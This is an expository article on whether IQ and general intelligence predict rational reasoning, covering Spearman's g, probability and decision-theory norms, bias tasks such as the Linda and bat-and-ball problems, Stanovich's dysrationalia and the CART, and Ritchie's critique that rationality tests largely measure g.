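# Whether IQ and general intelligence track the capacities needed for rational reasoning

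## What IQ tests measure and what theories of rationality require

Psychologists use "intelligence" to mean a general mental ability that varies between people and that IQ tests estimate. Rationality is how well someone's beliefs fit the evidence and how well their choices serve their goals. Researchers define and measure the two separately, although people often expect a clever person to see through bad arguments and decide well. Researchers disagree about how well one predicts the other. The answer also matters for superintelligence, because a definition based on mental tests might cover different systems than one based on success at goals.

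Verbal definitions of intelligence do not settle whether IQ tracks rationality, because what IQ tests measure depends on their items and on what psychologists do with the scores. In 1994, 52 experts published a definition in the *Wall Street Journal*, which the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman quotes in Scientific American's *IQ and Society*. It describes intelligence as a very general capability that includes the ability to "reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly". If reasoning is part of intelligence by definition, high intelligence should bring at least some rationality, but nobody scores IQ tests against that definition.

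### How psychologists obtain g

Most familiar IQ tests consist of short, varied subtests in which people explain what words mean, complete a series of pictures, repeat digits backwards or copy a pattern with blocks. By convention, testers convert the total to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 15, so about 95% of people score between 70 and 130, as Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues explained in *Intelligence*, a 1996 report for a task force of the American Psychological Association. "IQ" stands for "intelligence quotient", because testers once divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age. A modern IQ instead shows how a person's score compares with other people's. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the mean, which doesn't mean that the person is 30% more intelligent than average.

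The case for a general ability rests on correlations. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from -1 to 1. At 0, one score doesn't help predict the other, at least linearly, and at 1 it predicts the other perfectly. In between, you can predict how many standard deviations someone will be from the mean on one measure by multiplying their distance from the mean on the other by r. If two measures correlate at 0.5, people two standard deviations above the mean on one will average one standard deviation above the mean on the other. The square of r is the share of variance the two measures have in common, here 25%.

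Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, noticed that the correlations among mental tests follow a pattern. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared the rankings of boys at a preparatory school in four groups of lessons, in music, and in telling apart two tones of nearly the same pitch. He found these correlations:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
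|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation in the table is positive, and the values shrink, almost without exception, from left to right and from top to bottom. Spearman explained this pattern by proposing that all these activities draw on one common factor to different degrees. A test's loading is its correlation with that factor. If the common factor is the only thing that two tests share, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, and loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.30. When tests are ordered from highest loading to lowest, these products shrink across and down the table, much as Spearman's correlations do. Factor analysis is the family of methods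 for estimating the loadings from the correlations. The common factor found in a varied battery of tests is general intelligence, or g.

The pattern found in only thirty-three boys has held up in later research. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found positive correlations between tests in all of them. A general component accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance, sometimes more. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts the usual range at 40 to 60%. At 40%, a typical test's loading on the general component is about 0.63. The remaining differences come from narrower domains such as memory or processing speed, skills specific to each test, and error. When the same people take two different batteries, each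 with a varied set of tests, the two g factors correlate highly, so the choice of battery makes little difference to someone's rank.

One division below g is between fluid and crystallised intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems by reasoning. A common measure of it is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out the rule behind a set of abstract patterns. Crystallised intelligence is acquired knowledge, which testers assess through vocabulary, general knowledge and some number skills. Deary and colleagues report that average scores on fluid tests decline from young or middle adulthood, while crystallised scores stay fairly stable into old age.

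g is an example of a latent variable: nobody observes it directly, and researchers infer it from what several imperfect measures have in common. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate the idea with a set of mediocre thermometers. Read them all in many places, run a factor analysis on the readings, and the factor that emerges is temperature, even though every single instrument is poor.

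Measurement error lowers correlations, and estimating latent variables is one way to correct for this. Spearman already had a formula for the correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A measure's reliability is how well it agrees with a second measurement of the same thing. In his data, the Latin exercises correlated with the French ones at 0.59, the two Latin exercises with each other at 0.66, and the two French ones with each other at 0.71. The corrected correlation between Latin and French is 0.59 / √(0.66 × 0.71), or 0.86.

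Correcting for the unreliability of the tests can change how closely intelligence appears to track rationality. Suppose an IQ test with a reliability of 0.9 correlates at 0.40 with a reasoning test whose reliability is only 0.5. The raw scores share 16% of their variance. After correction, the correlation is about 0.60 and the shared variance 36%. Both correlations can be correct because the corrected one estimates the relationship between the abilities behind the tests, not between the scores themselves. That estimate depends on the reliabilities being accurate.

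The nature of g is still unsettled. Neisser and colleagues listed several candidates, including a mere statistical regularity, a kind of mental energy, an ability for abstract reasoning and the speed of neural processing. A quarter of a century later, Deary and colleagues wrote that its meaning was still unknown. g may be a real attribute that causes test scores, as temperature causes thermometer readings. Alternatively, any two tests may use some of the same elementary processes, and this overlap would be enough to make their scores correlate. Van der Maas and colleagues favour a network account in which separate abilities, such as language and thinking, help each other grow during development. On that account, g is like an economic index, which summarises the state of the economy but does not drive it. Kaufman takes a similar view of IQ in Scientific American. The correlations in the table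 fit all of these accounts equally well, so they cannot show which is correct.

### What theories of rationality require

Theories of rationality set a standard for what a person ought to believe or do, rather than starting from differences between people. A whole population could meet that standard or fall short of it.

Epistemic rationality requires people to hold beliefs in proportion to the evidence. Instrumental rationality, which philosophers also call practical rationality, requires people to choose the actions that best serve their goals, given what they believe. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of how computer scientists have used the concept of rationality, connects this distinction to the one between rational reasoning and rational behaviour. Behaviour counts as rational if it achieves the best expected outcome, and correct inference is only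 one way to achieve that.

The usual standard for epistemic rationality is probability theory. A person's degrees of belief should be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability: each lies between 0 and 1, the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1, and a conjunction ("A and B") is never more probable than either of its parts. The traditional argument for coherence is that someone with incoherent degrees of belief will regard as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6, and no rain also 0.6. They should think 60 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and also for one that pays £1 if it does not. If they buy both, they spend £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather.

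Coherence governs beliefs at one moment. Bayes' rule governs how they should change when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a person picked at random tests positive, the probability that they have the disease is about 2%. Among 1,000 people screened, on average 1 will be ill and test positive, and about 50 of the 999 healthy people will also test positive, so only about 1 in 51 people who test positive is ill. In the formula, this is 1 × 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999), or 0.0196. The positive result is strong evidence, since it is 20 times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one, but the prior odds of illness were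 only 1 to 999. Psychologists call the 1 in 1,000 the base rate. Answering 95%, because the test is wrong for only 5% of healthy people, is a tempting mistake that ignores this rate, and psychologists call it base-rate neglect.

The prevailing standard for rational choice is expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the theory's slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. An act's expected utility is found by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if the act is chosen, then adding the results. The theory presupposes consistent preferences. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of utilities can represent those preferences. Starting with B, that person would pay a little to swap B for A, then A for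 C, then C for B, and would end up with B again and less money.

Suppose the patient who tested positive can have an operation. They assign a utility of 100 to being healthy without an operation, 90 to being healthy after a needless operation, 70 to being ill and operated on, and 0 to being ill and untreated. With a 2% chance of illness, the operation has an expected utility of 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 70 = 89.6, and doing nothing has 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 0 = 98, so the patient should decline. With a 95% chance of illness, the expected utilities are 71 and 5, so the patient should accept. The two options have equal expected utility when the chance of illness is 1 in 8.

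The same example separates the two sorts of rationality. A patient who neglects the base rate, believes that the chance is 95% and has the operation has made an epistemic error but chosen correctly given that belief. Another patient correctly works out the 2%, holds the values above and still has the operation, which is the wrong choice given that belief and those values. A test of only one of these capacities would detect only one of these two errors.

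The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls expected utility theory a minimal account of rationality, one that covers how beliefs, desires and preferences fit together but not whether the desires are appropriate or the beliefs reasonable. It is also a theory of how people should decide, which may differ from how they do decide. Not everyone accepts it as a complete account of rational preference. The encyclopedia's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four sources of trouble: infinite or unbounded value, goods that people cannot compare on one scale, probabilities too vague to express as a single number, and aversion to risk.

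No one can calculate the expected utility of every available act. The economist Herbert Simon instead proposed bounded rationality, in which people with limited time, knowledge and computing power take the first option that is good enough. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi regard this as a more realistic goal than perfect rationality in most environments, although it sometimes means missing the best outcome.

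### From norms to test problems

To test whether people meet these standards, psychologists write bias tasks, which are problems where an intuitive answer comes quickly to mind but differs from the normative answer, the one that logic, probability theory or decision theory prescribes. The screening problem is a bias task because its low base rate makes the intuitive answer, about 95%, too high. If the base rate were 50%, that answer would be approximately correct, and the problem would not distinguish people who ignored the base rate from people who used Bayes' rule.

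The Linda problem, devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, tests the rule about conjunctions. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. People are asked whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but it is tempting because the description fits a feminist far better than a bank teller. If the chance that Linda is a bank teller is 5%, and 90% of bank tellers who fit her description are feminists, the second option has a probability of 4.5%. No other numbers would make it more probable than the first, so the experimenter can mark the answer without knowing anything about Linda.

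The best-known problem involves no probability. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. This is the first of three such items in the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Its tie to rationality is looser than that of the Linda problem, because the right answer is a matter of arithmetic. The puzzle is meant to reveal whether a person checks a first thought before accepting it.

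Psychologists often test instrumental rationality by checking for consistency, because they can spot a contradiction without knowing a person's goals. They might describe a health programme to one group as saving 200 of 600 patients and to another as letting 400 die. The outcome is identical, so a preference that changes with the wording violates the norm of consistency. Larger instruments, such as the 20-subtest Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), combine many kinds of problem into one score.

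Bias tasks have much in common with IQ test items. Neisser and colleagues describe the analytic problems suited to test construction as clearly defined and formulated by other people, with all the necessary information supplied and a single right answer. The bat-and-ball puzzle fits this description, but it also has a lure, a tempting wrong answer. The wording of the items cannot show whether resisting a lure takes an ability that IQ tests miss or only more of the one they already measure.

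### Three readings of the claim

People who hold that intelligence and rationality are different things may mean any of three claims.

They may mean that the two are uncorrelated, so that knowing someone's IQ doesn't help predict how they will do on bias tasks. This bold claim is easy to test. A clearly positive correlation found repeatedly in large, varied samples is enough to refute it.

A more modest claim is that intelligence and rationality correlate, but well below 1. If both scores follow the usual bell curve and correlate at 0.5, a third of people with above-average intelligence are below average in rationality. What counts as "well below" is partly a matter of judgement, and the measured correlation also depends on the method. Correcting for unreliable tests raises it, while testing only students at a selective university usually lowers it, because their IQs vary less than those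 of the general population.

The remaining claim is a causal one, that raising intelligence does not raise rationality, or that raising rationality does not raise intelligence. Correlations among people cannot establish this. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children because both increase with age, but larger shoes do not improve vocabulary. And if every adult in a sample already has as much of an ability as a task needs, differences in that ability will not predict their scores, although giving it to someone who lacked it would help them a great deal. Van der Maas and colleagues make a related point about psychology in general. The amount of training may explain why some people play chess better than others but explain almost nothing about how anyone plays. They also doubt that g is a cause. If it is only an index, there may be no single thing to raise, and a programme that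 improves scores on pattern puzzles could leave a person's handling of evidence unchanged.

If a careful study of a broad sample found a correlation of 0.4 between IQ and a battery of bias tasks, that would be strong evidence that the two are correlated. It would also favour the claim that the correlation is imperfect, though how strongly would depend on how reliable the battery is. To learn whether raising intelligence would also raise rationality, researchers have to change people's intelligence and then measure their rationality.

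## The view that intelligence and rationality are different things

The psychologist Keith Stanovich and his colleagues Richard West and Maggie Toplak have argued since the 1990s that IQ tests leave out a large part of good thinking. They say that intelligence and rationality correlate well below 1 for most kinds of reasoning, and close to zero for certain biases. Many other critics complain that IQ tests neglect empathy, motivation or social skill. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) reply that these critics concede too much by suggesting that the tests fully cover thinking itself.

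### Dysrationalia

In 1993 Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. He modelled it on "dyslexia", as he explained in the 2009 Scientific American article *Rational and Irrational Thought*. One of his examples was two former schoolteachers in Illinois who believed the Holocaust was a myth and took their children out of the local school because its history lessons covered it. He also cited a survey of Canadian members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQ scores, in which 44% believed in astrology, 51% in biorhythms and 56% in visitors from outer space. The survey shows that a high IQ does not rule out such beliefs, but without matching figures for people with average scores, it can't show whether a high IQ makes them less common.

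Robert Sternberg, a psychologist known for his own theory of intelligence, objected that the concept had no theory behind it and that Stanovich had not explained why people become dysrational or how anyone could measure it. Sternberg also feared that people would use the word against anyone whose beliefs they rejected, and he pointed out that nobody had conclusively disproved astrology or visits by aliens. Stanovich answered that the term applies to how a person arrives at a belief, particularly how they weigh the evidence for and against it, not to the belief itself. He added that people could misuse the word "intelligence" in the same way.

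That reply is sound in principle, but a survey of beliefs reveals little about how people arrived at them. Bias tasks are better evidence because the experimenter supplies all the information and logic or probability theory determines the correct answer. Stanovich came to rely on them and developed the missing theory mainly in *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009) and *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* (2011).

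### The three-part model

Stanovich's theory extends the older idea that people think in two ways. Type 1 processes are fast and automatic, like recognising a face or thinking of "10 cents" when reading the bat-and-ball puzzle. Type 2 processes are slow, deliberate and tiring, like multiplying 17 by 24. Evans and Stanovich (2013) trace such dual-process theories of reasoning to the 1970s and 1980s. In their version, Type 1 processes produce a default answer, which people give unless Type 2 reasoning intervenes.

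In *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, Stanovich argued that two types of thinking are too few to explain why some people reason more rationally than others. He split Type 2 thinking in two, making three "minds". These are groups of processes, not separate brain regions.

The autonomous mind consists of the Type 1 processes. Some are innate, and others are skills that have become automatic through practice. Stanovich holds that people differ relatively little in how well these processes work.

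The algorithmic mind is the capacity to carry out deliberate reasoning. It includes holding several pieces of information in memory, suppressing an automatic response, and working through an imagined situation without confusing it with the real one. People differ considerably in this capacity. On Stanovich's account, it is what IQ tests measure, especially tests of fluid intelligence.

The reflective mind consists of a person's goals, beliefs and thinking dispositions. A thinking disposition is how someone tends to think, for example how readily they look for evidence against their own view or how long they consider a problem before answering. These tendencies affect whether a person starts to reason deliberately and when they stop.

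The distinction between the algorithmic and the reflective mind follows one that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others drew between levels of explanation. A driver might take a wrong turning because they looked at the map and could not work out the junction in time, which is an algorithmic failure, or because they felt sure of the way and never looked, which is a reflective one. A test of map reading would predict only the first kind of mistake, since the driver who never looked may read maps very well.

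Rationality needs all three minds in Stanovich's model. In Visser's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009), Stanovich pointed out that people need accurate beliefs to achieve their goals. Someone with great reasoning capacity who never questions a false belief will pursue their goals badly. According to *Intelligence and Rationality*, a 2019 handbook chapter by the developers of the CART, individual differences in intelligence and rationality are imperfectly correlated because the two concepts occupy different places in the model.

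This argument explains how the correlation between IQ and rationality could be below 1, but not how far below. If people with more reasoning capacity also tended to have more careful dispositions, IQ could predict rationality very well even though the two are distinct in the model.

### Ways to fail a bias task

A person generally has to do three things to give the normative answer to a problem with a lure, as Stanovich (2020) details in *Overcoming Miserly Processing*. They must know a rule or method that yields the right answer, notice that their first answer conflicts with that rule or method, and hold the first answer back long enough to work out a better one. Stanovich calls this last step override. He uses "mindware", a term he took from the cognitive scientist David Perkins, for the rules, facts and strategies that a person needs to retrieve from memory.

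These requirements depend on one another. Someone who has never learned the rule about conjunctions has no means of noticing that their answer to the Linda problem breaks it. Stanovich therefore arranges the possible outcomes by how well a person has learned the relevant mindware:

| How well the person knows the rule | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly or not at all | The intuitive answer meets no competition | Wrong, through missing knowledge |
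| Well enough to apply it if reminded | The person does not notice the conflict | Wrong, through failed detection |
| Somewhat better | The person notices, but the intuition wins | Wrong, through failed override |
| Well | The person notices and works out the answer | Right, with effort |
| So well that it is automatic | The rule comes to mind at once | Right, without override |

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had the experience described in the middle row. He wrote that he knew the right answer to the Linda problem, but a voice in his head kept insisting that she could not be just a bank teller. Most people who get it wrong feel no such struggle, and Stanovich counts their mistake as a failure to engage Type 2 thinking. But the psychologist Wim De Neys and his colleagues found that people who give the intuitive answer sometimes take longer over a conflict problem, or show changes in brain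 activity and bodily arousal, which suggests that they registered the conflict.

A puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque shows how the three failures differ. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The choices are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined". More than 80% of people choose "cannot be determined", according to the Scientific American article, but the right answer is "yes". Anne is either married or unmarried. If she is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

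People might give the same wrong answer to this problem, "cannot be determined", for different reasons. One person might never have learned to split a problem into cases and check each one. Another might know the method but see no need for it, because the missing fact about Anne makes "cannot be determined" look obviously right. A third might start checking, find that the answer is "yes" if Anne is married, and then lose track or give up before reaching the other case.

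Changing the instructions helps to distinguish between these explanations. Most people can reason through every case once they know they have to, for instance when "cannot be determined" is not among the options. So most of those who fail have the knowledge and mental capacity they need but don't use them unprompted. Stanovich, West and Toplak found that people with high IQs were only slightly more likely to reason through every case without being prompted.

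Someone who answers "cannot be determined" may well be thinking deliberately, but only about the easiest description of the problem, in which Anne's status is unknown. Stanovich calls this "serial associative cognition with focal bias" in his full classification. It is part of a general tendency to choose the way of thinking that takes the least effort, which psychologists call being a cognitive miser. Cognitive misers usually rely on Type 1 processes, but they can also save effort within Type 2 thinking.

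People can also learn false rules that harm their decisions. A gambler who believes that black is "due" after a run of reds may apply this rule carefully and lose money. Stanovich calls such beliefs contaminated mindware. Careful reasoning from them makes a person's choices worse, so more deliberate thinking is not always more rational.

The scheme's weakness is that it is hard to tell from a wrong answer which failure caused it. Stanovich stresses that no task measures one kind of error alone, and that detection and knowledge may be a single process. The bat-and-ball puzzle mainly requires people to notice a conflict, but fluency with arithmetic also helps. Questions about percentages mainly require knowledge, because they have no tempting wrong answer. The Linda problem requires a lot of both detection and knowledge.

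### Best performance and usual performance

People taking an IQ test know that the questions are hard and that the tester wants their best effort. In Stanovich's account, this is the main reason IQ tests can measure Type 2 thinking accurately and still be a poor guide to rationality. Because the test situation prompts people to think hard, the results don't show who would have done so unprompted. A bias task gives no such prompt, and its tempting wrong answer makes further thought seem unnecessary.

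Psychologists distinguish maximal performance, which is how well someone can do, from typical performance, which is how well they usually do. An announced inspection of a restaurant kitchen, for example, shows how clean the cooks can keep it, but not how clean it usually is.

The bat-and-ball puzzle is the clearest example. Shane Frederick found that large numbers of students at Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrongly answered "10 cents". These students could certainly have solved the puzzle if someone had warned them about it. Their errors show that high ability does not guarantee correct reasoning, but to find out whether ability helps, one would need to compare them with less able people who took the same test.

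Bias tasks may also not reveal how people typically think. They lack the warning that an IQ test gives, but students in a psychology experiment still know that somebody will look at their answers. They may think harder than they would in a shop or a polling booth, or less hard, because nothing depends on the result.

### The size of the correlations

Stanovich and West put the correlations between intelligence and performance on probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. These tasks include using base rates, testing hypotheses, and judging whether two things vary together. Stanovich's article in Scientific American separates the correlations by source of error. IQ correlates with avoiding miserly thinking at 0.20 to 0.30, and with having the necessary mindware at 0.25 to 0.35.

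Stanovich expected mindware to correlate somewhat with IQ, because people acquire it partly through education, and IQ scores also tend to reflect education. But schools often teach these reasoning tools late or not at all. One of his examples is a medical trial in which 200 treated patients improved and 75 did not, while 50 untreated patients improved and 15 did not. The treated patients did slightly worse, with 73% improving compared with 77% of the untreated patients, yet most people conclude that the treatment works. The arithmetic is easy for anyone who knows to check the comparison group, but an intelligent person who has never learned to do this may not think of it.

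Correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 mean that the two scores share 4% to 12% of their variance. People with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above the mean, would on average be only 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations above the mean on such a task. If both scores follow the bell curve, about 40% of people with above-average intelligence would score below average on the task. Stanovich's claim that dysrationalia is common follows if a single task is a fair measure of it.

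However, single tasks are unreliable measures, and combining them raises the correlation. In one of the experiments behind these figures, published in 1998, Stanovich and West gave seven reasoning tasks to nearly 530 students. They estimated the students' ability from total scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, which correlates highly with g. The strongest correlation, 0.41, was for judging whether hard-to-believe conclusions follow logically from their premises. An example is "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk", which is valid although its conclusion is false. The weakest, 0.17, was for outcome bias, in which people rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly. The sum of the standardised scores from all seven tasks correlated with the SAT at 0.55.

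The higher figure arises because each task has its own quirks and error, which partly cancel when an experimenter adds the tasks together, as happens in an IQ test. A correlation of 0.55 means that the two measures share about 30% of their variance. Intelligence therefore predicts fairly well how someone will do across several biases, though it is a poor guide to whether they will fall for a particular one.

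The students were also more alike in ability than the general public, which lowers correlations. Stanovich and West accept that correcting for this and for unreliable tests is reasonable, but maintain that the corrected correlations still leave room for large gaps between a person's intelligence and their rationality. They also found that thinking dispositions helped predict scores on reasoning tasks even after accounting for ability. This supports the reflective mind more directly than a low correlation with IQ does, since noisy tests alone could produce a low correlation.

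### The biases that ability does not predict

The evidence for the bold claim comes mainly from Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*. Across seven studies, they found that a large number of biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. The list includes some of the most famous effects in the field:

- **The conjunction effect:** the mistake that the Linda problem invites.
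- **Framing:** choosing differently when only the wording changes.
- **Anchoring:** giving a higher estimate after seeing a high but irrelevant number.
- **The sunk-cost effect:** persisting with something because of money already spent.
- **Omission bias:** preferring harm that results from doing nothing to a smaller harm that results from acting.
- **Certainty effects:** giving extra weight to a guaranteed outcome in a way that violates expected utility theory.

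Base-rate neglect and outcome bias were also largely independent of ability in this kind of study. Stanovich (2013) and his colleagues found that myside bias, too, had very little relation to intelligence across many kinds of experiment.

In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found four biases that more able participants did tend to avoid. One was denominator neglect. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red ball, and can draw either from a bowl with 1 red ball in 10 or from one with 8 in 100. Many people are tempted by the larger bowl because it has more red balls, but it gives an 8% chance of winning, while the smaller bowl gives 10%.

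Another was probability matching. If a die has four red faces and two green ones, the best way to predict a series of rolls is to say "red" every time, which is right two-thirds of the time. Many people say "red" on about two-thirds of the rolls and "green" on the rest, which is right about 56% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3).

The other two involve logic. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, as with the whales. Matching bias appears in the psychologist Peter Wason's four-card task. The cards show A, K, 8 and 5, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Around 90% get it wrong, and about half of all people choose A and 8, the cards that match the wording of the rule. The right choice is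 A and 5, since a vowel behind the 5 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 8 could.

### One version or both

The results depend heavily on whether each participant sees both versions of a problem (a within-subjects design) or separate groups each see only one (a between-subjects design). Stanovich and West limit their claim that the classic biases are independent of intelligence to between-subjects designs.

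The health programme can be described as saving 200 of 600 patients or as letting 400 die. Participants who see both descriptions can notice that they mean the same thing and answer consistently. This takes some reasoning, and more intelligent people are more likely to manage it. Participants who see only "saves 200" have given no other answer to contradict, and nothing on the page suggests that the wording matters, so high intelligence is of little help to them.

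Stanovich and West used a one-version design to study attitudes to dangerous cars. They told one group of Americans that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. They told another group the same about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and asked whether Germany should ban that. The Scientific American article gives the results:

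| | Ban sales | Ban from the roads |
|---|---|---|
| German car in the United States | 78.4% | 73.7% |
| American car in Germany | 51.4% | 39.2% |

No individual in this experiment was inconsistent, since anyone who would ban or allow one car might have said the same about the other. The bias appears only in the difference between the groups. To find out whether ability matters, researchers have to compare the size of that difference in more and less able participants. If the gap on sales were 27 percentage points in both halves of the sample, the bias would be unrelated to ability. Comparing two gaps takes many more participants than measuring one, so a null result is convincing only if the sample is large.

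Stanovich's list of requirements explains why ability should help in some designs and not in others. He argues that people will give the intuitive answer, however able they are, if they lack the mindware or if nothing alerts them to a conflict. If they know the rule so well that it comes to mind automatically, they will be right without effort. Their capacity decides the outcome only when they know the rule, notice the conflict and have to work to suppress the intuition. In the bowl problem, for example, both bowls are in view and most people can compare 1 in 10 with 8 in 100, so more able participants can use their advantage.

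The one-version results matter in practice because people usually see only one description of a choice in everyday life. A patient may hear that an operation has a 90% survival rate without also hearing that it has a 10% death rate. If intelligence helps only when people see both descriptions, it will protect them from framing effects less often than experiments that show both versions would suggest.

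These null results indicate that intelligence gives little protection in such situations. They do not show that some other trait, which deserves the name of rationality, gives more, though people sometimes draw that conclusion. To show that, researchers would have to find people who habitually restate a question in other words, or ask themselves how they would judge the reverse case, and show that these people are less biased when they see only one version.

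### The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking

Sternberg had asked how anyone could measure dysrationalia. Stanovich, West and Toplak gave their fullest answer in 2016 with the CART, which they presented in their book *The Rationality Quotient*. It has 20 subtests and four questionnaires on thinking dispositions, which do not count towards the total score. In Visser's *Interview with Keith Stanovich (2016)*, Stanovich describes what it covers:

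| Part of rationality | What the CART assesses |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | Incoherent probabilities, overconfidence, base-rate neglect, explaining chance events, myside bias, failing to seek contrary evidence or consider alternative hypotheses |
| Choices | Reasoning through all the cases, framing effects, relying on feelings for difficult evaluations, overweighting short-term rewards, being swayed by vivid or irrelevant details |
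| Helpful knowledge | Numeracy, financial literacy, knowledge of risks |
| Contaminated mindware | Superstition, hostility to science, belief in conspiracy theories |

Stanovich and West divide rationality into fluid and crystallised parts, by analogy with intelligence. The fluid part consists of the dispositions that lead people to think rationally, and the crystallised part consists of the knowledge that helps or hinders them. Stanovich and West expect both parts to be more varied than the corresponding kinds of intelligence. They think no single type of item could measure fluid rationality as well as Raven's matrices, a single type of puzzle, measure fluid intelligence. The subtests therefore range from ones that depend mostly on knowledge to ones that depend mostly on noticing and resisting a tempting wrong answer.

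Sixteen of the subtests measure performance, and people cannot fake a good score on them. The four on contaminated mindware are questionnaires, where a person can hide a belief in horoscopes to make a good impression. Leaving these four out barely changes how people rank.

The reliability of the whole test, estimated from how consistently people score across the subtests, is 0.86. The median reliability of the individual subtests is 0.73, and four fall below 0.60. The total score is therefore much more reliable than a person's score on any one bias, and the measured correlation between a single subtest and IQ is likely to be too low.

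Stanovich does not expect the CART to yield a general factor as strong as g. The largest component in the scores accounts for 30.7% of the variance, compared with about 40 to 60% in batteries of mental tests. He told Visser that this is no reason to doubt the concept of rationality, which he likened to driving skill. If braking, cornering and knowledge of the rules of the road each affect how many accidents a driver has, they are all parts of driving skill, whether or not people who brake well also corner well.

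The comparison is a good defence of measuring rationality, but it also implies that if the components of rationality vary partly independently, the correlation between IQ and the total score will depend on which components the designers include and how much weight they give each one. A test with more numeracy items would probably correlate more strongly with IQ than one with more items on myside bias.

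Stanovich also said that the team built the CART without reference to intelligence and was not trying to predict anything beyond what IQ predicts. They chose the subtests because decision theory and cognitive science treat these skills as parts of rational thought. That choice justifies calling the CART a test of rationality, but it doesn't show how far people's scores on it differ from their IQ scores. If total CART scores correlated very highly with scores on IQ-type tests, the CART would be measuring mostly the same differences between people as those tests do.

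## The view that rationality tests measure general intelligence

Stuart Ritchie and Timothy Bates, psychologists who worked on intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, think that rationality tests mostly measure general intelligence (g). They accept that clever people sometimes do foolish things, but they think people differ on rationality tests largely because they differ in g. In their view, Stanovich has therefore not found a large gap in IQ testing.

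### Ritchie's review of the CART

The main evidence comes from the CART's own developers. Stanovich, West and Toplak gave the full test to people who also took a short mental ability test of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. Ritchie (2017), in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, pointed out that total scores on the two tests correlated at 0.695. He found this astonishing in a book that presents rationality as something IQ tests ignore.

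The CART shares just under half its variance with IQ-type tests, because the square of their correlation, 0.695, is 0.48. Ritchie wrote that it shares "over two thirds of its variance" with them, though he gives the correct figure later in the same sentence. He seems to have read the correlation as a percentage.

He also expected the overlap to grow if researchers used a fuller IQ test and estimated latent variables. The CART has a reliability of 0.86. If the short ability test had a reliability of 0.9, which is a guess, the corrected correlation would be 0.695 / √(0.86 × 0.9), or 0.79, and the shared variance 62%. Other data support this expectation less. Burgoyne (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, estimated latent variables for 331 people and found a correlation of 0.54. Stanovich's team also gave a shorter CART to 372 university students and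 found a correlation with ability of about 0.50, perhaps partly because students differ less in ability than other people do.

The 0.695 is more impressive given what the ability test contained. Finding the opposite of a word involves no probabilities or choices between gambles, yet tests of this sort predicted performance on a battery full of both. Ritchie is not surprised, because of what Spearman called the "indifference of the indicator", the principle that any demanding mental task measures g to some degree, whatever the task is about. In Spearman's 1904 study, for example, schoolboys' rank in Classics correlated at 0.66 with their ability to tell two tones apart, although knowing Latin does not help with hearing pitch. If the principle is right, a hard problem about base rates also measures g, even if the psychologist who wrote it did not intend it to.

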